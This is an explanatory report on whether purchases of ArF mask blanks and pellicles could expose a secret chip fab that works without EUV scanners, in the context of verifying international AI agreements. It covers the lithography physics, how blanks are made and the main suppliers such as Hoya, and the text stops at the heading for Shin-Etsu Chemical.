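# DUV mask blanks and pellicles: whether their supply can reveal secret chip production

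## How a fab without EUV uses masks, and why its suppliers might expose it

Chipmakers use photolithography to print circuits onto silicon. A machine called a scanner sends light through a patterned glass plate, called a photomask or mask, and a lens projects a shrunken copy of the pattern onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that is later cut into chips. A mask starts as a mask blank, a polished glass plate with a thin film on one face and no pattern. After patterning the blank, the mask maker mounts a transparent membrane, called a pellicle, over the pattern to keep particles off. A chip factory, or fab, needs new blanks and pellicles for as long as it produces chips.

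Those supplies might also be evidence of secret chip production. Some researchers want governments to be able to make verifiable agreements that limit the largest AI projects. Verification depends on knowing where the advanced AI chips are, so a government could evade an agreement by making such chips in secret. Its secret fab might be a factory unknown to inspectors, or an undeclared production line inside a factory they visit regularly.

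Much of the thinking about how to detect a secret fab focuses on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners. These machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm) to print the finest layers of today's leading chips, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells them. But a fab can also make AI chips on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners if it exposes each dense layer several times. DUV scanners are far more common, and China has many. Inspectors looking for a fab without EUV therefore need to track some other purchase that the fab cannot avoid. Mask blanks and pellicles are candidates because each extra exposure needs a mask.

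### One layer, from design file to wafer

A processor's designers describe each layer, such as the lowest level of copper wiring, as shapes in a computer file. The file goes to a mask shop, the plant that turns blanks into masks. Some mask shops belong to a chipmaker and work only for its fabs, while others sell to many customers. Software at the mask shop converts the shapes into instructions for a machine that draws them with a beam of electrons.

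A separate company makes the blank and ships it to the mask maker, which builds the mask on it, as the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering described in late 2018. The plates have a standard six-inch format. An ASML-led group wants to enlarge it to twelve inches, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung to adopt ASML's High NA EUV for memory chips by 2028*. Because the format is standard, a blank made for one customer will work just as well for another if the film is right.

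The film on a binary blank only blocks light, while the film on a phase-shift blank lets a little light through with its phase reversed, which sharpens the edges of printed lines. The electron beam draws the wiring pattern into a sensitive coating (the resist) on top of the film. The shop then develops the resist and etches the film away wherever the pattern calls for clear glass. Staff inspect the plate, repair what they can and mount the pellicle on its frame. A particle that settles on the pellicle's membrane is out of focus and does not print.

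At the fab, a scanner projects the mask's pattern onto the wafer. The most advanced DUV scanners use ArF immersion, in which an argon fluoride (ArF) laser supplies 193 nm light and a thin layer of water fills the gap between lens and wafer. The lens reduces the pattern to a quarter of its size, and the scanner prints it repeatedly across the wafer. The fab then develops the resist on the wafer, etches trenches where the light fell, fills them with copper, and starts the next layer with the next mask. All the masks for one chip design make up a mask set, which for an advanced processor contains dozens of masks.

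A fab uses each mask on many wafers. It needs new blanks when it introduces a design, revises one or replaces a worn mask, so its purchases depend more on the number of designs than on the number of chips. This helps a secret fab stay hidden, because it could make a single AI processor in large volume with far fewer blanks than a lawful fab with many customers would use.

### Why one dense layer takes several masks

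Engineers measure how tightly lines sit by their pitch, the width of one line plus the gap beside it. The smallest half-pitch that a scanner can print in one exposure follows a short formula:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide an angle of light the optics can collect, and a larger one gives a sharper image, as a larger camera lens does (The Korea Times, *Samsung, ASML expand partnership to introduce next-gen lithography by 2028*, 2026). ArF immersion reaches a numerical aperture of 1.35. The factor k₁ stands for everything else in the process. It cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure of dense lines, because a pattern forms only if the lens collects at least two of the beams into which a fine grating splits the light.

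The smallest half-pitch that one immersion exposure can print is 0.25 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nm, which is a pitch of about 72 nm. Makers rate their best immersion scanners at a half-pitch of 38 nm, or a pitch of 76 nm, and fabs like some margin, so a pitch of 80 nm is a reasonable working figure.

A 7-nanometre-class processor (the name is a generation label, not a measurement of anything on the chip) needs wires at a pitch of around 40 nm, which is too fine for a single DUV exposure. The simplest remedy is to split alternate wires between two masks, each with a pitch of 80 nm, which one exposure can print easily. The fab exposes and etches the first half of the wires, recoats the wafer, and then does the same for the second half with the image shifted by 40 nm. An error in the shift moves half the wires closer to their neighbours, and a large enough error ruins the chip.

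Self-aligned double patterning avoids that risk. The fab prints temporary ridges at an 80 nm pitch, coats them evenly with a thin film, etches away the film everywhere except on the ridges' sides, and then removes the ridges. This leaves two thin walls for each ridge, at a 40 nm pitch. The walls join around the ends of the ridges, so the fab needs at least one more mask to cut them apart. If the fab repeats the cycle using the walls as new ridges, the pitch drops to 20 nm, which is called quadruple patterning.

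| Method for one dense layer | Pitch the scanner prints | Final pitch | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single exposure | 80 nm | 80 nm | 1 |
| Double patterning, wires split between masks | 80 nm | 40 nm | 2 |
| Double patterning, self-aligned | 80 nm | 40 nm | 1, plus 1 or more to cut |
| Quadruple patterning, wires split between masks | 80 nm | 20 nm | 4 |
| Quadruple patterning, self-aligned | 80 nm | 20 nm | 1, plus 1 or more to cut |

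Engineers call all of these methods multipatterning. According to Semiconductor Engineering, the EUV scanners that chipmakers were installing in 2018 had a resolution of 13 nm, so they could easily print the 40 nm layer with one mask. Multipatterning needs more masks and more steps, and alignment gets harder with each pass. At the time, though, two immersion passes took no longer than one EUV pass, because a 193 nm scanner could run non-stop at 250 wafers an hour, while an EUV machine processed 125 an hour and was out of action for a fifth to a third of the time.

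TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, showed that year that the method works commercially when it put its first 7-nanometre process into production using only immersion scanners. The fabs that depend on the method now are Chinese, because the Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV scanner to China. The largest belongs to the contract chipmaker SMIC. In December 2025 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, identified a new SMIC process called N+3 in the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor. N+3 was denser than SMIC's earlier 7-nanometre-class process but much less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. Huawei also sells AI accelerators called Ascend. Its main model of 2025, the 910C, combines two 7-nanometre-class processors in one package, and its September 2025 roadmap scheduled the next series, the Ascend 950, for 2026. A fab without EUV can already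 make AI chips in quantity, so a secret one would not have to invent new technology.

### Proposals to watch a fab's suppliers

The idea of finding such a fab through its purchases comes from arms control. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketched how inspectors might account for every advanced AI chip with methods that nuclear inspectors already use. A state might evade this accounting by understating the output of declared machines, hiding extra machines in a declared fab, or building an undeclared fab. Baker's measures against an undeclared fab are satellite and other intelligence to spot construction, monitoring of "the sales of fab suppliers" for undeclared purchases of materials or machines, and challenge inspections to settle suspicions about a particular site. Inspectors would monitor purchases by declared fabs in the same way. Baker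 presents these measures as an illustration of what could work, not as a recommendation.

The nuclear cases in the same work give some idea of how useful supplier records are. Baker counts four states in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. The agency's routine procedures did not start any of the four investigations. Tips from national intelligence agencies mainly prompted those in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and in Iraq the agency had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. Purchasing records helped later on. When Syria claimed that certain material was for shielded radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, the shipping documents listed its end use as acid filtration. On that evidence, supplier records are more useful for disproving a cover story than for finding a site, although Baker also supposes that intelligence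 agencies are good at monitoring supply chains, so some of their tips may have begun with a purchase.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more confident. They write that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and that international rules with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect an attempt. Their argument applies less well to a fab without EUV, for two reasons. First, they expect that tracking critical components, such as EUV scanners, could probably prevent covert chip production for years. They add that this depends on whether other ways of making chips become viable, and multipatterning already is. Second, they are judging how hard it is to hide a whole supply chain, from materials to finished chips. The operator of a secret production line has much less to hide if its suppliers already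 serve lawful fabs next door.

They are less optimistic about tracking raw materials and component parts, which they rate as medium in feasibility, with one to three years to set up. They also doubt that raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. The same doubt applies to blanks, because an ArF blank can become a mask for a phone processor or a memory chip as easily as for an AI accelerator, and the supplier can't tell which from the unpatterned plate.

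Customs records might also reveal secret production. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments search import data for surges far beyond what a region's declared facilities need, and that banks flag unusual purchases. It also describes how a country could evade each method. Shell companies could defeat the financial checks, and making chips locally or using older ones could defeat the customs checks. Similarly, a country that makes its own mask blanks leaves no import record of them. For inspections inside fabs, this paper, too, treats ASML's EUV scanners as the telltale sign. It adds that inspectors could estimate a plant's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. That would also work for DUV scanners, provided that the inspectors had found the plant.

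In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues mostly consider how to find hidden clusters of AI chips, not secret fabs. They propose tracking chips from manufacture to destruction and relying on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. They include information from data-centre suppliers only among fifteen supplementary mechanisms, which they consider either very limited in scope or clearly open to circumvention. They still see a use for weak measures, because evading one can make a cheat easier to catch with a stronger one. For example, a state that hid a data centre under water to escape satellites might have to hire one of the few firms experienced in such work, and that firm's staff could reveal the project. The same argument applies to specialist suppliers of any kind, and it is the best reason to study the makers of mask blanks.

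It gains some support from an interviewee in the same work who had experience in hardware manufacturing. The interviewee said that many people in a company would by default learn of a change to an existing chip's mask, since software enforces approvals and the standard process involves a paper trail and several layers of sign-off. But a state that ran its own secret mask shop would write its own procedures.

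The discussions of suppliers in these four works don't mention mask blanks or pellicles. Baker (2023) refers to "chip manufacturing materials", and Scher and Thiergart's list includes raw materials, EUV machines and clean-room components. Whether blanks and pellicles belong on such lists is an open question, though it is much easier to answer for EUV blanks than for ArF blanks.

### The easier case: blanks for EUV

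EUV light reflects off its mask instead of passing through it, so an EUV blank is a mirror, with 40 to 50 alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum on low-expansion material, covered by an absorbing film. It is hard to make without defects. In 2018 the best EUV blanks cost more than $100,000 each, roughly ten times as much as blanks for older scanners. Semiconductor Engineering named two main suppliers that year, Hoya and AGC, both Japanese. Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, was considering entering the market.

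Eight years later the same two firms hold nearly the whole market. Hoya has about 70–75% and AGC about 20–25%, according to Eastmoney's *空白掩膜版供需矛盾凸显* (2026), a Chinese report from November that relays Korean press coverage. ITHome's *消息称豪雅空白 EUV 掩膜产能有限，影响三星电子芯片扩产*, published the same day, names the Korean trade outlet THE ELEC as the source. The figures are estimates from unnamed people in the industry, so they are useful only as rough magnitudes.

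Samsung's purchases of EUV blanks also show how closely a supplier knows its customers. Samsung is using about 5,500 this year and expects to use around 25% more each year for three years, reaching about 10,700. After its purchasing department simulated next year's production and found a jump in demand, it asked Hoya for more blanks. Hoya replied that it could not fully meet the request because other chipmakers' needs were also rising fast. Hoya's new 42-billion-yen plant in Singapore will not start production until the 2028 financial year. Samsung used to place 80% of its orders with Hoya and 20% with AGC, but after quality problems and specification changes at AGC, it now buys more than 90% from Hoya. It hopes to add the Korean supplier S&S Tech, whose blanks are in final evaluation. Their main film properties meet the requirement, but their particle count still has to come down.

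Anyone who knows how many EUV masks a process takes can check an order for blanks against a customer's plans. Samsung's 4-nanometre process takes 15 or 16, its 3-nanometre process about 20 and its 2-nanometre process 25 to 27, while its newest memory chips take between 4 and 10, depending on the generation. At the 2-nanometre rate, 5,500 blanks would make a little over 200 sets if every blank became a good mask and no masks needed replacing. A supplier that sells to so few chipmakers, and cannot meet their demand, would hardly overlook an unfamiliar buyer who asked for several hundred blanks.

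If an unfamiliar customer ordered EUV blanks, its location would matter even more than the quantity. A country without EUV scanners has no ordinary use for these blanks, so an order from there would suggest a research programme aimed at building a scanner, or a buyer acting for somebody else. Either would interest an inspector. A small order would not attract attention by its size alone, because small research orders are normal in this trade. In 2018 Hoya said that blanks with looser specifications, for engineering and evaluation, made up a high share of demand.

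Mask supplies are much less likely to expose a fab without EUV, because it buys the same blanks as lawful fabs all over the world, for scanners that its country openly owns. In a survey by the eBeam Initiative, an industry group, 2,185 of the 587,233 masks delivered in 2018 were for EUV, or about one in 270. Many of the rest were for processes much older than ArF immersion, so the total overstates how many orders could conceal a secret one, but many similar orders remain.

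### Four questions

Whether sales of ArF blanks and pellicles could expose a secret fab comes down to these:

1. Are the makers few and known? Two firms supply at least nine-tenths of all EUV blanks. For ArF blanks and pellicles the count has to include makers inside the secret fab's own country, who may answer to the government that is hiding it.
2. Do the makers know the final user? A blank maker sells to a mask shop, and the mask shop may work for many chip designers. TSMC had this trouble with finished chips. In 2024 it stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, after a chip that it had made for Sophgo matched one inside a Huawei Ascend processor. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.
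3. Would lawful demand hide the order? If a secret fab needs a few hundred blanks a year and the declared fabs around it use many thousands, its share could disappear among ordinary scrap, spares and test plates.
4. Can the fab stockpile, substitute or do without? A government that plans a secret fab years ahead could buy before any agreement begins. It might also accept poorer blanks at the price of more faulty chips, or run its masks without pellicles and clean them more often.

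## How a mask blank for ArF immersion lithography is made

The number of companies that could supply a secret fab with blanks depends on how hard blanks are to make. A blank is a six-inch plate of very pure quartz glass, a quarter of an inch (6.35 mm) thick, coated with films each less than 100 nm thick and topped with a layer of resist. ULVAC's *The Story Behind the Founding of the Group Companies* lists the steps at ULVAC Coating, a Japanese blank maker, in order as polishing, cleaning, film deposition and resist coating. The glass must be made before these steps, and the blank maker inspects the plate during them.

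### The glass

Natural quartz contains traces of metal that absorb 193 nm light, so glassmakers make synthetic quartz from a purified gas. *Synthetic quartz glass substrate for excimer lasers and making method* (Otsuka, Shirota and Sekizawa, 2007), a patent application from Japan's Shin-Etsu Chemical, describes the usual method. A burner feeds silicon tetrachloride vapour into a flame of hydrogen and oxygen, where it turns into fine particles of silica. The particles land on a rotating target, melt, and build up into a clear ingot. If the vapour is pure enough, metals in the glass stay below one part per billion, though sodium and copper can still diffuse in during later heating.

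The glassmaker reshapes the ingot into a block at 1,700 to 1,900°C, anneals it at 1,000 to 1,300°C to relieve strain, and saws it into slices. Shin-Etsu then heats each slice in a furnace for 5 to 24 hours and exposes it to ultraviolet light for 12 to 60 hours before polishing. The equipment is ordinary, and the hard part seems to be making every plate clean and uniform.

The glass has to absorb very little light and transmit it evenly across the plate. Otsuka and colleagues call for it to transmit at least 99.6% of the 193.4 nm light that enters it, with no more than 0.2% variation across the plate. Below 99%, the plate absorbs enough energy to change its refractive index and distort the image. Shin-Etsu Chemical's 2005 product catalogue, *Shin-Etsu's Synthetic Quartz Photomask Substrate*, gives a transmission of only 90.7%, but that figure includes losses from reflection. Quartz with an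 index of 1.560 reflects about 4.8% of the light at each face, so even glass that absorbed nothing would transmit only about 90.9%.

ArF laser pulses also damage the glass by breaking bonds between silicon and oxygen, which creates defects that absorb light. Dissolved hydrogen limits this damage, but too much raises absorption in a new plate, and too little lets absorption grow over time. In Shin-Etsu's accelerated test, two million strong pulses reduced the transmission of its main ArF grade by 0.2%.

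Immersion lithography also requires glass with low birefringence. Strained glass is birefringent, meaning it slows light by slightly different amounts depending on the light's polarisation, the direction in which the wave vibrates. This disturbs the polarised light that immersion scanners use to keep contrast at fine pitches. The patent application *Mask Blanks* puts the usual ArF requirement at 4 to 10 nm of delay between polarisations per centimetre of glass. Shin-Etsu's tentative specification for immersion was 1 nm or less through the whole plate, or about 1.6 nm per centimetre. The strain arises because the edge of a block cools faster than its centre, and careful annealing reduces it.

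More than one glass recipe works, so a newcomer would not have to copy one firm's process exactly. Otsuka and colleagues prefer glass with 300 to 1,200 parts per million of hydroxyl groups, which are left over from the flame. *Mask Blanks* claims glass with 100 parts per million or less and added fluorine.

Several companies sell suitable glass. Nikon's *Synthetic Silica Glass (NIFS Series)* lists photomask substrates among the glass's uses and includes a top grade for ArF light, and AGC sells its standard synthetic quartz for the same purpose. Shin-Etsu uses its own glass in its own blanks, but other blank makers have depended on outside suppliers. Ushida, Kobayashi and Ueno of Hoya, a leading blank maker, wrote in *Photomask Blanks Quality and Functionality Improvement Challenges for the 130 nm Node* (2000) that every property of the plate except its flatness depended on the quartz manufacturer.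 Inspectors might therefore track sales of ArF-grade quartz to a country that makes its own blanks. But the same families of glass are also used for lenses, windows and wafers, so an order for quartz is weaker evidence than an order for blanks.

### Cutting and polishing

*Method for Preparing Synthetic Quartz Glass Substrate* (Ishitsuka, Watabe and colleagues, 2020), another Shin-Etsu patent, describes the steps from block to plate as conventional. A wire saw slices the block into plates, which are then ground or lapped, rough-polished and precision-polished. In the patent's examples, a Komatsu saw cut panels far larger than a mask at 5 mm an hour. Saws and polishing machines of this kind have so many other uses that inspectors would learn little from their sales.

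A bump on the mask shifts the focus at the wafer, so the blank must be flat. A lens that reduces the image's width fourfold reduces height errors about sixteenfold, so a plate flat to 0.5 micrometres (µm) uses up roughly 30 nm of the 100 nm or so of focus a scanner has at the finest pitches. Shin-Etsu's standard ArF grade was flat to 0.5 µm, with better grades at 0.25 and 0.1 µm. Thickness can vary much more, by about 5 µm according to *Mask Blanks*, because the scanner focuses on the patterned face.

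Flatness alone does not keep newcomers out. ULVAC's *Companies with Roots in their Local Communities Underpin the Global Manufacturing* (2017) says that ULVAC Coating's polishing subsidiary could achieve a flatness of 0.3 µm or less at a time when ULVAC Coating mainly made blanks for general-use chips and had only a small share of the high-end market.

Polishing must also leave no damage. Shin-Etsu specified a roughness of 0.2 nm or less. Ushida and colleagues list scratches, pits and micro-cracks among the defects left by polishing and cleaning. Their example of a micro-crack was 0.4 µm long, 0.06 µm wide and 0.01 µm deep, too shallow for some mask inspection machines to detect. A Hoya manager quoted in Laser Focus World's *Mask makers battle substrate defects* called pits in the glass "the real killer". They are worse than specks on the film because a repair tool can't easily put glass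 back.

### Depositing the film

The blank maker puts the polished plate in a vacuum chamber, facing a slab of the film material, called the target. Ions of a gas such as argon knock atoms off the target, and the atoms settle on the plate. In this process, called sputtering, the maker can adjust the film's chemistry by adding oxygen or nitrogen to the gas. Franklin Kalk, then technology chief of the mask maker Toppan Photomasks, told Vogler of Solid State Technology that turning partly transparent molybdenum silicide into an opaque film took "a simple chemistry change in the deposition of the film".

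ULVAC Coating grew out of ULVAC, a maker of vacuum equipment, and started with sputtering machines that its parent had built. In 1970 ULVAC commercialised what it describes as the first blanks with a hard chromium film, a coating it had developed for sunglasses. These are the simplest kind of blank. ULVAC can clearly equip a blank plant, but it is less clear whether other blank makers buy its sputtering machines.

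An opaque film has to reach an optical density of about 3, meaning that it lets through one thousandth of the light. A phase-shift film has to let through a set share of the light and also delay it by half a wave. Take a film of thickness d and refractive index n, the factor by which the film slows light. A wave of length λ completes n × d ÷ λ cycles inside the film, while light in the clear gap next to it completes d ÷ λ cycles over the same distance. The difference is (n − 1) × d ÷ λ. The two waves are exactly opposed when the difference equals one half, which gives

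thickness = wavelength ÷ (2 × (n − 1))

A mask shop can create the half-wavelength phase shift in the glass by etching every second opening deeper. Shin-Etsu gives an index of 1.56035 for its ArF quartz, so the extra depth is 193.4 nm ÷ (2 × 0.56035), or about 172.6 nm. Molybdenum silicide films have a higher index and can be thinner. Lithography simulations commonly use about 2.34 for the standard phase-shift film, which gives a thickness of 193.4 nm ÷ (2 × 1.34), or about 72 nm.

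How much light gets through depends on a second property of the film, its extinction coefficient k. Leaving reflections aside, the share is e raised to the power of −4πkd ÷ λ. The same simulations use a k of about 0.59, which gives roughly 6% at 72 nm. The maker therefore has to get n, k and the thickness right together, across the whole of every plate. A thickness error of 1%, or 0.7 nm, changes the phase by 1.8 degrees.

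The 6% of light that passes through the film has about a quarter of the amplitude in the clear gap (the square root of 0.06), but with the opposite sign. The total amplitude must therefore pass through zero at the border between gap and film, and the resulting dark line sharpens the printed edge.

### Which film for which layer

| Film | Light it lets through | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium binary | About 0.1% | Coarser layers |
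| OMOG (opaque molybdenum silicide) | About 0.1% | Fine lines printed by immersion |
| 6% phase-shift | About 6% | Fine lines and contact holes |
| High-transmission phase-shift | Roughly 15–20% | Small holes and other difficult patterns |
| Etched quartz | Nearly all, half of it delayed | Very dense lines, usually with a second mask to trim them |

*Photomasks for Semiconductors*, by the mask maker Tekscend Photomask, describes plain binary masks as suited to lines wider than the exposure wavelength. A chip has many layers with lines this wide, so even an advanced design needs some ordinary blanks, which a fab can buy from many more sources.

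Engineers wanted a thinner film for immersion scanners because the openings in the mask are so narrow that the side walls of a thick film disturb the light. Toppan points out that a phase-shift film can't get thinner without losing its half-wave delay, and chromium was already as thin as it could be while staying opaque. Toppan, IBM and Shin-Etsu therefore developed OMOG, an opaque version of molybdenum silicide. According to Levenson, who interviewed Kalk for Solid State Technology, binary masks were outperforming 6% phase-shift masks in many immersion applications.

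*Development and Characterization of a Thinner Binary Mask Absorber* (Faure, Badger et al., 2010) describes how the three companies thinned OMOG from 60 nm to 47 nm. To keep the film opaque, they had to raise its molybdenum and silicon content. This made it more reflective, so they adjusted the layers to bring the reflection back within limits. The mask shop also had to change its etching recipe, because the new film eroded faster in the gas that etches chromium. A film change that is simple in the sputtering chamber can therefore still require a lot of work afterwards.

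Both versions of OMOG have a 5 nm chromium hard mask on top. Resist wears away during etching, but thick resist can't hold very fine lines because they tend to collapse. With a hard mask, the resist only has to survive the etching of 5 nm of chromium, and the chromium then protects the film below from a different gas. This let Faure and colleagues use resist only 100 nm thick.

Hoya took another route, a tantalum-based film, which its engineer Osamu Nozawa describes in Nikon Precision's *Advanced Binary Film for 193 nm Lithography Extension to Sub-32 nm Node*. He rejected chromium because deposits formed on it under ArF light, and silicon because a changed layer grew on its surface. Tantalum had neither problem. A 51 nm film was opaque enough, and its line width changed by less than 1.5 nm after a total dose of 100 kJ/cm².

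If a layer needs 30 mJ/cm² at the wafer, the mask receives perhaps 3 mJ/cm² per exposure, because the lens concentrates the light. The 100 kJ/cm² dose then corresponds to more than 30 million exposures, or around 400,000 wafers at 80 exposures each. A secret line running 10,000 wafers a month of a single design would take more than three years to reach that dose. Dirt and repeated cleaning would probably make the mask unusable sooner, but a durable film further reduces the small number of replacement blanks that such a fab has to buy.

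### Inspection and resist

Blank makers look for particles, pits in the glass and pinholes in the film. The main inspection tools are the MAGICS machines from the Japanese company Lasertec, which scan the plate with laser beams. Lasertec (2025) calls MAGICS the de facto standard for blank makers checking plates before shipment and for mask shops checking them on arrival. Lasertec has a commercial interest in this claim, but Shin-Etsu's 2005 catalogue supports it by giving the defect limit for a standard plate (no more than 20 defects of up to 0.5 µm) as a MAGICS measurement.

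Tools that can inspect the blanks needed by a fab without EUV have been on sale for years. Lasertec launched a model for blanks at the 14 to 7 nm generations when EUV was running late (Lasertec 2014), and a later model handles both EUV and optical blanks (Lasertec 2018). The American company KLA, then called KLA-Tencor, had made inspection tools for patterned masks since 1978 but entered the market for dedicated blank inspection only with its FlashScan machines, which it says can examine bare plates, films and resist (KLA-Tencor 2017).

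A government that built its own blank industry would probably want machines from one of these two firms, and a sale to a new blank maker might be as informative as a sale of blanks. But mask shops buy the same machines, so knowing the customer's name would not be enough to tell whether it planned to make blanks. A blank maker could also inspect plates by eye, though more crudely. Ushida and colleagues wrote that blank makers such as Hoya still relied on careful visual inspection in 2000, because they could spend only a couple of minutes on each plate, while a mask maker could spend a couple of hours. ULVAC still had people checking each plate for scratches in a dark room in 2017. Visual inspection would hardly be enough for the finest layers.

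Finally, the maker spreads resist over the film and bakes it. Advanced blanks use chemically amplified resist, in which each electron from the mask writer sets off a chain of reactions, which speeds up writing. The layer has to be even because any variation changes the width of the lines. Shin-Etsu Chemical also develops this resist itself, according to its *Photomask Blanks*. Chemically amplified resists age, which limits how long a coated blank stays usable. A government could stockpile uncoated blanks, or strip and recoat aged ones, if its mask shop could coat plates well enough.

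### What multipatterning adds

When two masks share a layer's wires at a 40 nm pitch, the gap between neighbouring wires is about 20 nm, so a 4 nm shift narrows the gap on one side by a fifth. Scanner errors and wafer distortions use up much of the allowance. If the masks may contribute 1 nm, their patterns may differ by 4 nm on the masks themselves, because the lens shrinks mask errors fourfold. Across a pattern about 132 mm long, that is one part in 33 million.

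Thermal expansion alone can exceed this. Shin-Etsu gives the thermal expansion of its quartz as 5 × 10⁻⁷ per degree, so a pattern 132 mm long grows by 66 nm if the plate warms by one degree. The scanner can correct for uniform growth by adjusting its magnification, but it corrects much less well for movement that varies across the plate.

Stress in the films causes that kind of movement. A film under stress pulls or pushes on the glass, and when the mask shop etches part of it away, the glass relaxes and the pattern moves. Faure and colleagues measured the stress by removing one film at a time and recording how the plate's flatness changed. The chromium hard mask pulled inwards and the molybdenum silicide pushed outwards, though the thin version pushed much less. They then compared the pattern's position in the resist with its position after etching. The thin film reduced the change in scale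 by 60 to 80%. On a test plate with dense and open areas, the thick film moved by different amounts in each, while the thin one moved almost evenly.

The danger is probably greatest when the two masks have very different patterns, such as one for temporary ridges and one for cuts, because the plates then relax differently. Two masks that each carry half of a layer's wires should relax more alike. Differences in flatness matter too, since the scanner clamps each plate and bends it slightly. Nozawa's tantalum film changed the flatness of three test plates by at most 14 nm and their magnification by at most 0.1 parts per million. Blanks this good make multipatterning easier, and a fab that couldn't get them would have to keep its other errors smaller.

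### Why an EUV blank is harder

An ArF blank needs one or two films, while the mirror on an EUV blank needs at least 80. The mirror's stack of silicon and molybdenum is 280 to 300 nm thick, according to *Ion Beam Deposition Technology for EUV Photomask* (Lee, 2022), a presentation by the American equipment maker Veeco. With 40 pairs, each pair is about 7 nm thick, close to half the EUV wavelength, so the reflections from all the pairs add up. Even a good mirror of this kind reflects only a little over two-thirds of the light and absorbs the rest as heat, which is why EUV blanks use low-expansion glass.

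EUV and ArF blanks differ most clearly in their sensitivity to defects. A bump on an EUV mirror changes the light's path both on the way in and on the way out, so a bump of a quarter wavelength, or 3.4 nm, is enough to reverse the light's phase. A pit in the quartz of an ArF blank would have to be about 173 nm deep to do the same. By this measure, an EUV blank is about fifty times more sensitive to surface height, and a flaw under its reflective stack can't be reached for repair. In a release carried by Solid State Technology as *Veeco Ion Beam Deposition technology reaches significant milestone*, Veeco called defects in EUV blanks practically impossible to repair.

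Veeco, which sells the machine, also says that its ion beam system is the standard tool for depositing the mirror stack, and dates its first research system to 1996. If so, the long development would help explain why so few firms make EUV blanks. ArF blanks don't appear to depend on any single deposition machine. The hard steps are making low-strain glass, polishing it without leaving pits, and depositing films with consistent thickness, phase and stress from plate to plate. A capable glass or coatings company could start with blanks for older chips and work up to these.

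### What a buyer could accept

A secret fab might manage with worse blanks than a commercial fab would buy. In *Adoption of darkfield blank inspector to enhance yield of optical reticles*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe how defects carry over to the finished mask when a mask shop neglects the quality of its blanks, leading to rework and lost masks. They were promoting KLA's FlashScan, so they had a reason to stress the problem, and their abstract does not quantify it.

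In a simple model where fatal defects fall at random and a blank has D of them on average, the chance that a mask has none is e^(−D). About 90% of masks are good at D = 0.1, and about half are at D = 0.7. A mask shop that needs 60 good masks would therefore start with about 120 blanks at D = 0.7 instead of 67 at D = 0.1, and would spend more hours on its mask writer. A government could easily afford that, but if it bought the blanks abroad, their poor quality would nearly double its order, which a supplier might notice.

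The shop can also remove surplus film, patch pinholes, and position the pattern so that opaque film covers a pit in the glass. Poor placement and uneven phase are harder to fix because they affect the whole plate, and they would leave the fab with fewer working chips on every wafer.

A missed defect is more expensive when the mask is for a large AI processor. A scanner exposes an area of 26 by 33 mm at a time, which might hold eight phone processors but only one large AI chip. A defect that prints ruins one in eight of the phone processors, but it ruins every AI chip made with the mask unless it falls in a part that the designers can switch off, such as a spare processing core. A secret fab would therefore have good reason to use its best blanks for the finest layers and cheaper ones for the coarse layers.

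## Who sells ArF blanks to chipmakers

Chinese mask shops buy almost all their ArF blanks from two Japanese companies, Hoya and Shin-Etsu Chemical, according to *晶片產業之戰* (2026), an article from the Hong Kong news outlet HK01. Its writer spent several months talking to staff at seven or eight Chinese mask shops and blank makers and at one Japanese supplier. The article gives no percentages for ArF. Some of the people it quotes work for Chinese blank makers, who gain from stressing how much China depends on Japan.

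Guanshi Technology, a Chinese mask maker, gave a mostly similar account to the Shanghai Stock Exchange in March 2026. It said that it buys its blanks and pellicles from well-known Japanese and Korean makers, and that rival Chinese mask shops have much the same suppliers. It expects to buy the better blanks that 28-nanometre masks need from the same companies. The mention of Korea doesn't contradict HK01, because about 96% of Guanshi's mask sales so far have been for processes coarser than 65 nm, where Korean blanks compete well.

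### Hoya

Hoya makes blanks for EUV scanners and for every kind of DUV scanner. Its ArF films include the tantalum film that Nozawa described and a molybdenum silicide phase-shift film that it first developed for older scanners. HK01 reports that Hoya accounts for more than half of Chinese sales of blanks for KrF scanners, which use 248 nm light, and for the even older i-line scanners.

Hoya's *Review of Operations* attributes steady growth in DUV blanks in the company's 2025 financial year to more demand from China and a better mix of the DUV blanks that customers use alongside EUV. A fab with EUV scanners uses them only for its finest layers and prints the rest with DUV light, so it also needs good ArF blanks.

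Hoya's chief executive, Eiichiro Ikeda, told analysts in July 2026 that the company was not investing in extra DUV capacity and that the number of DUV blanks it sold was not rising much (Hoya's *2027年3月期第1四半期決算説明会トランスクリプト* (2026)). Revenue still grew by a mid-single-digit percentage that quarter because customers were moving from low-end to mid-range blanks and from mid-range to high-end ones. He expected sales of EUV blanks to grow by about 20% over the year.

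Profit may explain the difference. In *근거 있는 자신감* (2025), analysts at the Korean broker DS Investment & Securities assumed that Hoya's operating margin on DUV blanks is 30%, and inferred from this that its margin on EUV blanks must be above 70%.

If a secret buyer suddenly wanted several hundred extra high-end ArF blanks, Hoya might have to delay another customer's order because its capacity is fixed, and its sales staff would probably ask why the buyer needed so many. But a Chinese mask shop that bought slightly more high-end blanks each quarter, and fewer cheap ones, would look like the typical customer Ikeda described.

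Hoya names a blank plant in Singapore. Its subsidiary in Chongqing, in western China, makes masks for display panels (Hoya's *Information Technology Domain*). Hoya does not publish which chip processes its ArF blanks serve, but customers use its DUV blanks alongside EUV, so some of those blanks must meet the requirements of the coarser layers in very advanced chips. An engineer who has bought and tested blanks for a leading Chinese mask shop told HK01 that customers wanted everything to match Hoya's product. A mask shop that changes supplier must spend time adjusting its process, which gives buyers a reason to stay with Hoya even when a cheaper blank is good enough.

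### Shin-Etsu Chemical

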